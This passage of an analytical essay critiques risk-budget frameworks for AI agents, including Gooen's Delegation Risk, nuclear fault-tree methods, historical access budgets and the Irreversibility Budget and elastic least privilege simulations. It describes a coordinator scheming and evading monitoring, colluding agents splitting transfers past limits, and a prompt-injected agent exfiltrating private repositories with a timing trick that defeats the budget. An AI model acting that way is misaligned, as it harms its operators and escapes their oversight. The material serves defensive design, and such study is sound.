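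The formula doesn't specify what period a probability covers. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Risk Calculator* gives a customer support bot a 5% chance of a wrong answer that costs $500, and counts this as $25 a month. If 5% is the chance per conversation and the bot has 1,000 conversations a month, the expected cost of wrong answers is $25,000 a month. The research assistant's probabilities have no stated period either, so they can be used in a monthly budget only if they are monthly.

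The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition* splits the same $1,770 into $1,276 from accidents and $494 from components acting against their principal. Of that $494, $400 comes from one assumption, that the coordinator has a 0.4% chance of deliberately granting excessive permissions. If the true chance is 4%, the total rises to $5,370, far over budget. This assumption is especially hard to check because, as Gooen notes, accidents leave traces in logs and tests, but a component acting against its principal may hide what it does.

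### The missing $1,000

Gooen then adds a checker that stops 99% of malicious deployments, which reduces their expected cost from $100 to $1. He gives the new total as $671, made up of $150 for the summariser, $520 for the coordinator and $1 for malicious code. This leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code, which the checker doesn't affect, so the correct total is $1,671.

The mistake makes the checker appear to remove 62% of the expected loss, when it actually removes 5.6%. By the framework's measure, the checker is worth at most $99 a month, which wouldn't pay for much of the formally verified code that Gooen has in mind. A review that halved the chance of buggy code would be worth $500.

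The error also affects a comparison with nuclear power. Gooen assumes that a plant aims for at most one core-damaging accident per million years of operation, with each accident costing $10 billion. That gives the plant an expected loss of $10,000 a year, which he finds roughly comparable to the assistant's $671 a month, or $8,000 a year. The assistant's corrected figure is about $20,000 a year, twice the plant's.

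But the plant's figure is also wrong. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1997) proposed a benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Safety* gives the same figure. At that rate, the plant's expected loss is $1 million a year, about 50 times the assistant's. The comparison depends almost entirely on which benchmark Gooen uses, so it can't show whether spending on AI safety is proportionate.

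### Passing trust along a chain

Components also delegate to one another. The Delegation Risk Framework gives each link between them a trust level from 0 to 1 and combines the levels along a chain. In an example from its *Risk Inheritance Algorithms*, a principal trusts a coordinator at 0.8, and the coordinator trusts another component at 0.7. The multiplicative rule gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the whole chain, while the minimum rule gives 0.7, the lowest level in the chain.

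Both rules make sense if a trust level is the probability that a component does its job correctly. The product is then the probability that both do, if their failures are independent. The minimum is the highest that probability can be, which happens if the coordinator fails only when the other component does. If the two never fail at the same time, the probability is only 0.5, because one fails 20% of the time and the other fails a different 30% of the time.

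Gooen recommends multiplication for safety-critical systems because he considers it the most conservative rule. But the true figure can be lower than the product, and one of his alternatives gives 0.50 by taking off another 10% for the length of the chain. The choice of rule matters more in long chains. For ten components that each work 95% of the time, multiplication gives 0.60 and the minimum rule gives 0.95.

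The framework can also raise a component's trust score when adding a second route to it makes the system less safe. Its sample program calculates the chance that at least one route is trustworthy, so two routes at 0.56 each give 1 − 0.44² = 0.81. This suits a job that needs only one good route. In containment, a single bad route may be enough to cause harm, and the chance that both routes are trustworthy is only 0.56² = 0.31.

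In the research assistant, the human trusts the coordinator at 0.95 and the coordinator trusts the code deployer at 0.85, for a combined trust of 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075. Gooen treats the remaining 19% as the share of the deployer's potential damage that passes back to the human. But trust levels don't measure losses, because if buggy code causes $20,000 of damage, the organisation loses $20,000 however much anyone trusted the components.

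The $1,100 for the code deployer already includes the probability of failure, so taking 19% of it, about $212, would leave out most of the expected loss. If both trust levels were 1, the share would be zero, even though the deployer would still release buggy code 5% of the time.

A sound calculation must account for how one component's failure changes the next component's behaviour. Suppose the coordinator misdirects 1% of tasks, and the deployer releases buggy code in 5% of ordinary tasks but 50% of misdirected ones. The overall chance of buggy code is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0545, so its expected cost rises from $1,000 to $1,090. This requires the chance of a second failure given the first, which a trust level doesn't provide.

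### What an expected loss hides

Suppose a company runs fifty agents, each with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a given month. The expected monthly loss is 50 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $25,000. This is true whether the agents fail independently or a single trigger, such as a poisoned update, makes them all fail together, but the risks are otherwise very different.

| Measure, per month | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
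|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance of losing at least $250,000 | 0.015% | 1% |
| Value at Risk, 95% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | $116,000 | $500,000 |

If failures are independent, the company loses money in about four months out of ten, usually $50,000 or $100,000. With a shared trigger, it loses $2.5 million in one month out of 100 and nothing in the rest. Both patterns fit a monthly budget of $25,000 in expected losses, but a company with $1 million in reserve could absorb the first for a long time, while the second would eventually bankrupt it.

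Banks use tail measures to describe rare, large losses. Value at Risk is the loss that a company has a chosen probability, here 95%, of not exceeding. It is zero for the shared trigger because the disaster happens in fewer than 5% of months. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of months. With the shared trigger, one-fifth of those months cost $2.5 million and the rest cost nothing, so the average is $500,000.

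Value at Risk is also a poor basis for dividing a budget. Suppose two independent agents each have a 4% chance of losing $50,000. Each has a 95% Value at Risk of zero, but there is a 7.8% chance that at least one loses the money, so their combined Value at Risk is $50,000. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the total is never more than the sum of its parts, as Tasche explains in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007).

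In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Accounting*, Gooen describes an insurer who cares about the variance of a loss as well as its expected size. But the formula and the research assistant's budget use only the expected loss.

### Sharing out the total with Euler allocation

A company that has measured its total risk may want to give each component a share of it. The obvious method is to remove each component in turn and see how far the total falls, but these shares may not add up to the total.

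The standard deviation measures how widely a loss varies around its average. If two agents have independent losses with standard deviations of $3,000 and $4,000, their combined standard deviation is √(3,000² + 4,000²) = $5,000. Removing the first agent lowers this by $1,000, and removing the second lowers it by $2,000. Assigning each agent only the reduction from its own removal therefore leaves $2,000 of the $5,000 unassigned.

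Euler allocation, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler, gives component i the share

RCᵢ = xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ

Here R is the total risk and xᵢ is the component's exposure, such as the amount a bank has invested. The derivative ∂R/∂xᵢ measures how quickly the total risk rises as that exposure grows. In the example, the shares are 3,000² ÷ 5,000 = $1,800 and 4,000² ÷ 5,000 = $3,200, which add up to $5,000. Tasche explains that the shares always add up to the total risk if doubling every exposure also doubles that total.

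For expected shortfall, a component's share is its average loss in the cases that are worst for the whole system. The next table shows these shares for the research assistant before Gooen adds the checker. The calculation assumes his probabilities are monthly and independent, and averages losses over the worst 1% of months.

| Component | Expected loss | Share of total | Loss in the worst 1% of months | Share of total |
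|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | $150 | 8.5% | $5,600 | 7.5% |
| Code deployer | $1,100 | 62.1% | $18,400 | 24.9% |
| Coordinator | $520 | 29.4% | $50,100 | 67.6% |
| Total | $1,770 | 100% | $74,100 | 100% |

Designers should start with the code deployer if they care about the average month, or with the coordinator if they want to avoid very bad months. The checker also looks more useful in very bad months, since it lowers the average loss in the worst 1% of months by about 13%.

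Gooen claims in Delegation Risk that his framework is the first to use Euler allocation to combine risks across hierarchies of AI systems. However, his formula doesn't need it, because expected losses add up and Euler allocation returns the same $150, $1,100 and $520. Euler allocation does make a difference with a tail measure, but that requires knowing how likely the components are to fail together, which Gooen's tables don't record.

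The Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* illustrates the method with an organisation that has an annual risk budget of $10 million. Research and engineering get $4 million each and operations gets $2 million, with further divisions down to $300,000 for a human approval step. Dividing a total at several levels is sound. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) describes how a bank can use Euler allocation to divide its risk among business units and then among types of loss. But Gooen chose his amounts so that they would add up, and didn't calculate them from any measure of risk.

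He acknowledges that AI systems lack a suitable risk measure. A bank can estimate how increasing an investment by 1% would affect its total risk, but a coordinator either has a permission or doesn't, and doubling its permissions may not double the possible loss.

Even banks find the shares hard to estimate. Tasche cites research in which estimates of each part's contribution to tail risk were very volatile. Under expected shortfall, a part that offsets other parts' losses can get a negative share, according to *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018). A checker that prevents other components' losses might therefore get one too, whereas the verifier in Gooen's example has a budget of $400,000.

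### How nuclear engineers divide a target

Nuclear engineers often start with a target for the whole plant and work down to its parts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large application of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with an accident and maps the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and maps what happens next depending on whether each safety system works.

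If several safeguards must all fail for an accident to happen, engineers multiply their probabilities of failure, provided the failures are independent. If any one of several failures is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when the events are rare. They can then divide the overall target among the routes to the accident. In aviation, for example, each type of catastrophic failure must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. An airliner has about 100 such types, so together they may cause at most about one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours.

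Gooen draws a fault tree for harmful code reaching a company's live systems, with a target probability of less than one in a million per year.

| Route | What must go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Checks fail | Code review (10⁻²), automated code analysis (10⁻²), tests (10⁻²) and human approval (10⁻¹) all fail | 10⁻⁷ |
| Coordinator schemes | The coordinator schemes (10⁻³), defeats redundancy (10⁻²) and evades monitoring (10⁻²) | 10⁻⁷ |
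| A person bypasses the checks | Someone overrides the system (10⁻²) with malicious intent (10⁻⁴) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Any of these | | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is above the target, which Gooen doesn't mention. In the tree, the first two routes use 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the target and leave 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the third, so the chance of an override must fall from 1% to below 0.8% to meet the target.

The tree also has the earlier problem with time periods. The target is annual, but a code review passes or fails each time someone submits a change. The first route has an annual probability of 10⁻⁷ only if one harmful change enters the process each year. With 1,000 such changes, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁴. If the human reviewer approves whatever the automated checks let through, it rises by another factor of ten.

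Another measure from nuclear safety, risk achievement worth, is the factor by which total risk would rise if one part were certain to fail. In Gooen's tree, the scheming coordinator contributes only 8% of the total risk, but the total would be 84 times as high if the coordinator were certain to scheme. This result hardly depends on the guess that coordinators scheme with a probability of one in 1,000, so it is a sounder reason to constrain the coordinator than the total risk is.

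### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Fault trees work best when engineers can list the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a list is much harder to make for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. They held a workshop with 22 experts and found problems with every source of data. Benchmarks show whether a model has a capability, but not how likely the model is to cause harm in use. Incident reports are biased and often lack detail, and experts struggle to make informed judgements without data from the other two sources.

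Another difficulty is that failures depend on one another. A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat the parameters as independent, an assumption they consider rarely justified.

For designers who have no data, Delegation Risk suggests a failure probability of 0.1 for the output of a language model and 0.01 for ordinary code. Gooen uses lower figures for the research assistant. Setting the probability of each of its three ordinary errors (misrepresenting a paper, deploying buggy code and misdirecting a task) to the suggested 0.1 raises the total from $1,770 to $3,350, which is over the assistant's budget.

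The Delegation Risk Framework's *Probability Priors* gives more detailed starting values:

| Component | Chance of an accident | Chance of deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tested code | 0.01% | 0% |
| Narrow machine-learning model | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| General language model | 9% | 1% |
| Agent that plans and acts | 20% | 14% |

The figure for code is one hundredth of the default of 0.01. Gooen also multiplies the chance of an accident by up to four for complex tasks and by up to five for sensitive fields. For a language model doing a very complex, safety-critical task, this gives a probability of about 180%, which is impossible.

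Gooen says most of these values are extrapolations, not measurements. He grades the estimate of deliberate harm by agents as speculative, a grade that the Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* defines as "not yet suitable for decisions". A risk budget for agents would still rely on that estimate.

Gooen responds to the estimation problem by starting with rough numbers and improving them using logs, adversarial tests and expert judgement. He considers the exact figure less important than using a consistent method, updating it regularly and overestimating when in doubt. This works well for ranking components, because an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the order. It works less well for setting a budget in dollars. If every probability in the research assistant is twice as high as he assumed, the ranking stays the same but the total rises from $1,770 to $3,540.

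Updating a risk estimate with new data works well for common errors. Gooen initially estimates a failure rate of about 9% for a language model that reviews code. After 100 correct reviews and two failures, standard Bayesian updating lowers the estimate to 5.3%.

Estimating the probability of rare failures takes far more data. To be 95% confident that a failure has a probability below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Gooen suggests a limit of one in a million per operation for some advanced components, which would take about three million trials to verify. He expects production data to reveal wrong estimates eventually, but a breach with a monthly probability of 1 in 10,000 happens on average about once every 833 years. The trials must also resemble real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

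Researchers can reduce the number of trials by searching for rare failures more efficiently. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts cause 12 models to consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and sets of prompts, so each applies to a particular model and mix of requests. An attacker can choose requests outside that mix.

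Some researchers use language models in place of experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a model to estimate how often attackers with AI assistance would complete one step of an attack, along with a minimum and a maximum. The range shows the uncertainty, but the true value may lie outside it.

Insurers can limit a loss even when they can't estimate its probability. In August 2026, the reinsurer Gen Re described an imaginary insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each covering losses of up to $2 million. From its records, the insurer can predict about 200 ordinary claims a year, costing $50 million. But 4,000 of its customers use the same AI coding assistant, and no record shows how often an attacker might poison the model behind it. The insurer can still calculate that claims from such an attack could reach $8 billion (4,000 × $2 million).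 If it limits each customer's cover for such an event to $100,000, it can lose at most $400 million, however likely the attack is.

An operator can limit an agent's losses in the same way. If none of the fifty agents can lose more than $5,000 in a month, the company can't lose more than $250,000, even if they all fail together. This is easiest for payments, since software can refuse any that go over the limit. Limiting the loss from a leaked document is much harder, because it depends on who reads the document and what they do with it.

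## Enforcing a risk budget while agents run

A company that splits a $250,000 risk allowance into $5,000 limits for fifty agents wastes most of it, because an agent that needs to risk $8,000 can't use what the idle agents have left. A shared budget avoids this by keeping a single balance for all the agents. Software deducts each action's risk from the balance before the action happens and refuses any action the balance can't cover. Security researchers who designed similar budgets for people had trouble deciding how much to deduct for each action.

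### Access budgets for people

*MarketNet*, a system that Yemini and colleagues published in 2000, priced the resources of a computer network and gave each client a budget. The prices and budgets together limited what an attacker could do.

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, brought the idea to the US government in December 2004. The panel called the classification system "broken" (Federation of American Scientists, 2004) and found its rules so unwieldy that frustrated troops often ignored them (Washington Times, 2004). JASON wanted to replace fixed classification levels with a price for each transaction, based on the chance that it would be compromised. Viewing a document once on a secure screen would cost less than taking away a paper copy.

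JASON's unit of payment was a risk token, which represented the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) explain in *Trading in Risk* that the plan multiplied this risk by the damage a leak would do, and that its final phase would limit the expected damage across the whole organisation.

In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues turned the proposal into a working model at IBM. The model has two boundaries, whereas an ordinary access rule has only one, between what it allows and what it forbids. The system allows requests below the soft boundary without using credit, and refuses any request above the hard boundary. For requests between the two, it deducts the risk above the soft boundary from the user's personal line of credit. If the soft boundary is 10 units, a request with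 a risk of 14 uses 4 units of credit. Managers later compare each person's results with the credit they used, and can raise or lower their credit.

Molloy and colleagues added a market, in which employees trade a fixed supply of tokens for an internal currency. They compared it in simulations with Bell-LaPadula, a military model that grants access by comparing a person's clearance with a document's classification. Bell-LaPadula produced more benefit but much more harm, and a lower return for the risk taken. The simulations were somewhat biased towards the market, because its risk estimates were never more than one standard deviation from the true risk.

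In *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013) applied budgets to systems that grant permissions by job. They were responding to a study of eight Norwegian hospitals, where staff used an emergency override for 17% of all record accesses, too many for anyone to check for abuse.

In this model, every task uses part of a person's budget, and tasks outside the person's job use more. For example, a hospital intern has 200 units for the week and wants to open a record that the intern's role doesn't cover. The system allows it but deducts 35 units, five times the normal amount. If a task would break a rule requiring two people to share a duty, the multiplier is infinite, so no budget is large enough.

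| Scheme | What it charged for | When the budget ran out |
|---|---|---|
| JASON's tokens, 2004 | Each access, by its risk, form and duration | The employee asked a manager for more |
| Fuzzy security and risk markets, 2007–08 | Risk above the soft boundary | The employee bid for more tokens |
| Budget-aware roles, 2012–13 | Every task, with a higher price outside the job | Access stopped and auditors could investigate |

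### Why pricing was hard for people

Cheng and colleagues point out that JASON's report contained no mathematical model for calculating what a token was worth. Their own method ranks requests by how likely misuse seems, then assigns a probability to each rank. They admit that these probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access rule is a guess about the future and that their method at least makes the guess explicit.

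Administrators also had to decide how large a budget each person should receive. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that earlier work had focused more on how to add a budget to access control than on how large it should be. Under Salim and colleagues' scheme, a hospital would have to set how much of the budget each task uses and estimate how often each employee performs it.

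Employees then had to decide whether each task was worth its price. Salim and colleagues worried that some would avoid opening records they needed, to save their budget for something more urgent, while others would spend whatever was left just before the budget expired. Prices can also reveal secrets. If a celebrity's medical record costs more to open, curious staff can work out from the price which record to look at. Salim and colleagues called for a study of how people would react but didn't run one.

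Parkinson and colleagues argue that agents remove some of these difficulties. A model can compare the prices of several possible actions without tiring, and its budget can refill every minute instead of once a year. But the old schemes relied on people having a motive to save budget, as a nurse might to avoid an audit, and a model has no inherent reason to save it. Software must therefore enforce the limit whether or not the model responds to prices.

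The risk estimates still need to be accurate. Molloy and colleagues wrote that limiting the number of tokens limits the damage even if the risk calculations are inaccurate, but this is true only of damage as the tokens measure it. If a company issues 1,000 tokens and estimates that each represents $100 of expected damage, its limit appears to be $100,000. If the true figure is $500 per token, the tokens allow $500,000 of expected damage.

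### How the Irreversibility Budget charges an action

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, September 2026) proposes a shared budget for large groups of agents. Each action draws on the budget according to its residual loss, the loss that remains after everyone has undone or recovered what they can. A draft order that the company can cancel therefore uses much less of the budget than a signed long-term contract for the same amount.

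The running example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company, which the paper calls the tenant, can tolerate a total residual loss of $250,000 in a trading day. Suppose one agent wants to place a $15,000 order:

1. Trusted software outside the agent identifies the type of action. It relies on the tool's identity, its signed specification, and the address and format of the request, and ignores any label the agent supplies. If it can't identify the action, it charges the highest rate that might apply.
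2. A pricing service sets the charge. In the simulation, the company recovers three-quarters of an order's value on average, so it loses $3,750 on a typical $15,000 order. The service charges for a bad case instead, using a loss that 95% of orders won't exceed. This is 52% of the order's value, or $7,800.
3. The software checks three balances, which belong to the agent, the workflow it is part of and the tenant. If $7,800 would take any of them over its limit, the software refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves $7,800 in all three at once, so that no other agent can spend the same money.
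4. If the order goes ahead, the software confirms the reservation as spent. If the order falls through, or the company later recovers its money, the software refunds the charge.

The balances reset after a fixed period, such as a day. A person can approve an order that would exceed the budget, but the software records the extra risk in a separate account and leaves the normal limit unchanged. Auditors can then tell which risks someone chose to accept.

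An equal split would work badly here because each agent's share of the $250,000 would be $5,000, too little for one $15,000 order. With a shared balance, the first few agents to need something can buy it, as long as the others don't all want to buy on the same day.

Most of the techniques are old. Databases have used reservations and compensating actions since the 1980s, and financial firms check their total exposure before a trade. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler combine them for actions as different as payments, deletions and software releases, and prevent the model from changing how much each action counts against the risk budget.

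### Fifty buyers and one price alert

The two researchers tested the budget in simulations of the purchasing company, each lasting 1,000 time steps. On average, the fifty agents would propose about 24 purchases during the calm steps. For 50 steps, a warning of rising prices made every agent 100 times as likely to buy, which added about 125 proposals.

With only the $50,000 cap and a limit on how often each agent could buy, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Its average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000, although every purchase complied with the rules. With the shared budget, it exceeded the tolerance in none of 300 runs, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.3% at 95% confidence.

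Without a shared budget, losses outgrew the tolerance as the number of agents increased. Ten agents stayed within it, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. Between 50 and 1,000 agents, the excess grew because the average loss stayed at about $12,000 per agent while the simulation kept the tolerance at $250,000. A company with 1,000 agents would probably accept a larger total loss than one with 50. Still, the result shows that a limit on each agent stops protecting the company if nobody revises it as the number of agents grows.

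Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops every agent once the observed losses reach the tolerance.

| Control | Average loss, as a multiple of the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Limits on each agent only | 2.4 |
| Circuit breaker, losses visible after 50 steps | 2.2 |
| Circuit breaker, losses visible at once | 1.03 |
| Shared budget | 0.48 |

The delayed circuit breaker hardly helped, because the rush to buy lasted only 50 steps and ended before the losses appeared. An instant circuit breaker came within 3% of the target without anyone having to price an action in advance. It could be reasonable for losses that show up immediately, but the harm from a leaked document or a bad contract may take months to appear.

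The shared budget's figure is low because its prices are cautious. At 52 cents per dollar ordered, a $250,000 budget covers about $480,000 of orders. The company loses a quarter of that on average, or $120,000, which is 0.48 of its tolerance. It therefore gives up some purchases that its tolerance would have allowed.

Most of the lost purchases came from the rush. The budget allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during it. If the alert was genuine, many of the refused orders may have been sensible. The basic ledger accepts any order that fits within the remaining budget, regardless of how good the order is. Once the budget was used up, later routine orders had to wait for the next period.

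A larger budget lets more of these orders through but weakens the protection. Doubling it led to losses above the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. A better remedy was an approver who could authorise up to 50 extra actions in each period. This let 93% of the orders after the rush go ahead and added $75,000 of approved exposure.

Attackers can also use up the budget. In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into payments small enough to pass the individual limits. Without the shared budget, all of it got through. With the budget, the attackers moved $459,000 however finely they split the payments, because the charge depends on the amount at risk, not the number of payments. But the charges on that sum used up about 95% of the company's budget, leaving little for honest agents. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the theft to $200,000.

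These results probably understate the loss from theft. Without the budget, the attack raised the average loss from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance, an increase of $375,000. This is a quarter of the $1.5 million stolen, so the simulation evidently assumed that the company would recover three-quarters of it, as it does for ordinary orders. If the company recovered nothing, the $459,000 would be 1.8 times the tolerance.

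A workflow budget also protects honest agents when another workflow misbehaves. Without one, the other workflows could complete only 48% of their normal work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%. Because the balance resets each period, attackers who can wait can still spread an attack out. Doing so over three periods got 72% of the attack past the budget.

### What happens when the prices are wrong

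The budget's guarantee covers only the charges it records. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish this from a guarantee about actual losses, which also requires the charges to be accurate. They tested several kinds of error.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges at half the correct level | Losses above the tolerance in 32% of runs |
| Charges at four times the correct level | Only 5% of the proposed value went through |
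| Attackers' final transfers labelled refundable | Losses above the tolerance in 77% of runs |
| Recovery falling from 75% to 25% during the rush | Losses above the tolerance in 59% of runs |
| The same fall, with new prices after five steps | Losses above the tolerance in 39% of runs |

Charging too much is the safer mistake because employees notice when agents stop working, but nothing alerts them when charges are too low. The software identifies actions itself to prevent the third error. If an agent could label its own transfers refundable, it could cause a large loss while being charged little. This protection depends on the people who write and audit the tool specifications, because a mistake in a specification has the same effect.

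The fall in recovery is harder to prevent. The event that makes every agent buy may also make the goods harder to return or resell. Prices that were right on an ordinary day would then be too low for every order in the rush. If all $480,000 of orders came from the rush and the company recovered only a quarter, it would lose $360,000 while the ledger still showed $250,000.

Raising prices during the rush helps only if the software reacts almost immediately. Waiting ten steps was no better than never reacting, even though the rush lasted fifty. This is because the agents propose about 25 purchases in ten steps. At $7,800 each, these use up $195,000 of the budget, and the routine orders before the rush have already used much of the rest.

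Accurate prices make a risk budget more useful. In a test that mixed refundable and final transactions, pricing risk by transaction type let agents complete 1.8 times as much business as a limit on the transactions' full value did. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the transactions were more alike, so a company whose agents all do similar things would gain little from detailed pricing.

The simulation also didn't test the design's refunds or its optional separate budgets for money, lost data and service failures, which are meant for harms that don't convert easily into dollars. Checking the balances took 2.6 microseconds on one machine that kept everything in memory. A real company would also have to save each charge to disk and coordinate between machines, to stop two agents from using the same part of the budget in different places.

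### Whether agents act together

A shared budget is most useful if agents tend to take the same high-risk action at the same time. The simulation assumed that they do, so the two researchers looked for evidence in 38,452 recorded runs from the public benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench, the latter of which simulates customer service. They counted actions such as paying, refunding, deleting and sending as external effects, which made up 22% of tool calls.

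In repeated attempts at 165 τ-bench tasks, the task largely determined which external effects occurred, and attempts at the same task agreed far more than they would by chance. This is weak evidence about a fleet, because agents that receive the same customer request ought to do the same thing, and a company's agents usually have different jobs.

In AgentDojo, a closer comparison, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction in a shared resource. For the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of agents produced the same external effect, and the lowest figure was 48%. The effect categories are broad, so two agents that sent different messages could count as agreeing, and the 84% is not the share of attacks that succeeded.

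The records show that shared text can lead many agents to take similar actions. They can't show whether the losses would also grow together, because benchmark actions cause no losses. The records therefore support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the situation their budget addresses is "the common case".

### Charging for permissions by the minute

The Irreversibility Budget counts an agent's actions against a risk budget, while elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, counts what an agent could do with the extra permissions it holds. A company might want both, because an agent can read a private file without causing any immediate loss that the first kind of budget would count.

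The scheme sets three limits. The baseline contains the permissions an agent always has, which don't use any of the risk budget. The envelope is the widest set of permissions the agent can obtain unless its owner changes the policy. The ceiling rules out certain permissions and combinations, however much of the budget remains. These include the combination forbidden by the Rule of Two: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally.

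An agent can lease permissions that fall between the baseline and the envelope. Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving each permission a power of 1 for reading, 3 for writing or 9 for administration. More powerful permissions expire sooner. In their example, an agent can hold a reading permission for up to 60 minutes and a writing permission for up to 20. The cost is

cost per minute = 1/(1 − φ) × Σ(h × power)

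The sum covers every leased permission, and h is a surcharge for repeated requests. It starts at 1, rises with each request and gradually falls back. The symbol φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would contain, counting permissions the agent has already given up. For the Rule of Two, the multiplier 1/(1 − φ) works out as follows:

| Dangerous properties in the session | φ | Multiplier |
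|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | None, because the system refuses the request |

The multiplier applies to everything the agent has leased, so a new permission can also raise the charge for existing ones. An agent therefore can't reduce its total charge by requesting a dangerous combination one permission at a time.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. Its baseline lets it read public issues. Strangers can write those issues, so the session already contains untrusted input and the multiplier is 1.5. Reading the code has a power of 1 and uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access would raise the total power to 4. The agent could then change something public, so the multiplier would rise to 3 and the agent would use 12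 units a minute.

The planning model receives both charges before it chooses. It first leases read access and finds the fault in six minutes. It then requests write access, and the surcharge for a second request raises the charge to about 14 units a minute, which the budget easily covers. Six minutes later, the agent finishes the repair and gives up both permissions. The task uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If the agent had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

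If the budget reaches zero, the system withdraws every leased permission. If a request exceeds the remaining budget but the other limits allow it, the owner can approve a top-up for that purpose alone. When an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions that go unused.

Parkinson and colleagues also describe an attack in which the agent follows a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code. The agent leases access to one private repository a minute, and each request uses more of the risk budget than the last. After eight repositories, too little of the budget is left for a ninth. The owner receives one request for 22 more repositories, and the budget soon runs out.

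This result depends on the agent keeping each repository open. With the same settings, an attacker could have the agent copy each repository in ten seconds and then give up access. Even after the surcharge rose to about 8, a read would use 3 × 8 ÷ 6 = 4 units of the budget, less than it regains in a minute. The agent could read all 48 private repositories in 48 minutes. The ceiling would still stop it from publishing them, but the budget would provide almost no protection.

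Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. They recommend using the ceiling or individual approval for anything that can't be undone. Their guarantees also assume the agent has no other route to its tools. If a connector keeps its own broad credential, the agent can use permissions the system never counted against the budget.

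Nobody has tested the scheme, and the figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make its behaviour easy to see. The largest uncertainty is whether models would respond to prices at all. When researchers labelled tools with their level of privilege, most models still switched to the powerful ones after an error. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents given no signal, agents told to use less privilege, agents shown prices without a budget, and agents shown prices with an enforced budget. If only the last group behaves better, the benefit comes from the limit and companies needn't show the model any prices.

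### How much of this is new

Access budgets and the use of prices to limit an attacker are both at least 26 years old. Subramanyam Sahoo's 2026 proposal for governing military agents had already used the term "irreversibility budget" for a simple running total that a person could extend.

The newer proposals change who shares the budget and who sees the prices. JASON and IBM limited an organisation's total risk by rationing tokens, and people who needed more had to request or buy them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge every agent's actions to one running balance, which covers different kinds of loss and can stop a burst of actions that stays within each individual limit. Salim and colleagues could already show an employee the price of a task. Parkinson and colleagues show it to the model that plans an agent's work, along with the price of keeping permissions the agent no longer needs. A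 simulation supports the shared balance, but the benefit of visible prices is still a hypothesis.

This history includes clear precedents for most of what Gooen claims to be the first to do in Delegation Risk, which is to "mathematically compose risks across hierarchical AI systems using Euler allocation". In 2007, Cheng and colleagues defined risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value, the formula Gooen applies to each harm. IBM's patent *Risk Adaptive Information Flow Based Access Control* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2011), filed in January 2007, describes setting an organisation's total risk tolerance and dividing it among the people or programs that request access. Later in 2007, Molloy and colleagues discussed passing risk tokens down an organisation's hierarchy, one level at a time.

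Those schemes mainly governed people, but researchers had also applied risk estimates to software agents. Cheng and colleagues cite 2005 work by Dimmock and colleagues, who estimated risk to make access decisions for autonomous agents. Gooen compares his framework with other AI safety proposals, such as AI control and Anthropic's scaling policy, but leaves out this research on access control. He also presents economic incentives as missing from technical safety work, although Molloy and colleagues had designed a risk market with incentives for honest behaviour.

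None of these earlier schemes used Euler allocation for a hierarchy of AI systems, so Gooen's claim may be literally true. But the method adds nothing to a budget of expected losses, and applying it to a tail measure would require estimates of how the components' losses are linked. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget failed in 59% of runs when it lacked that information.

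## AI control and the model that may work against its operators

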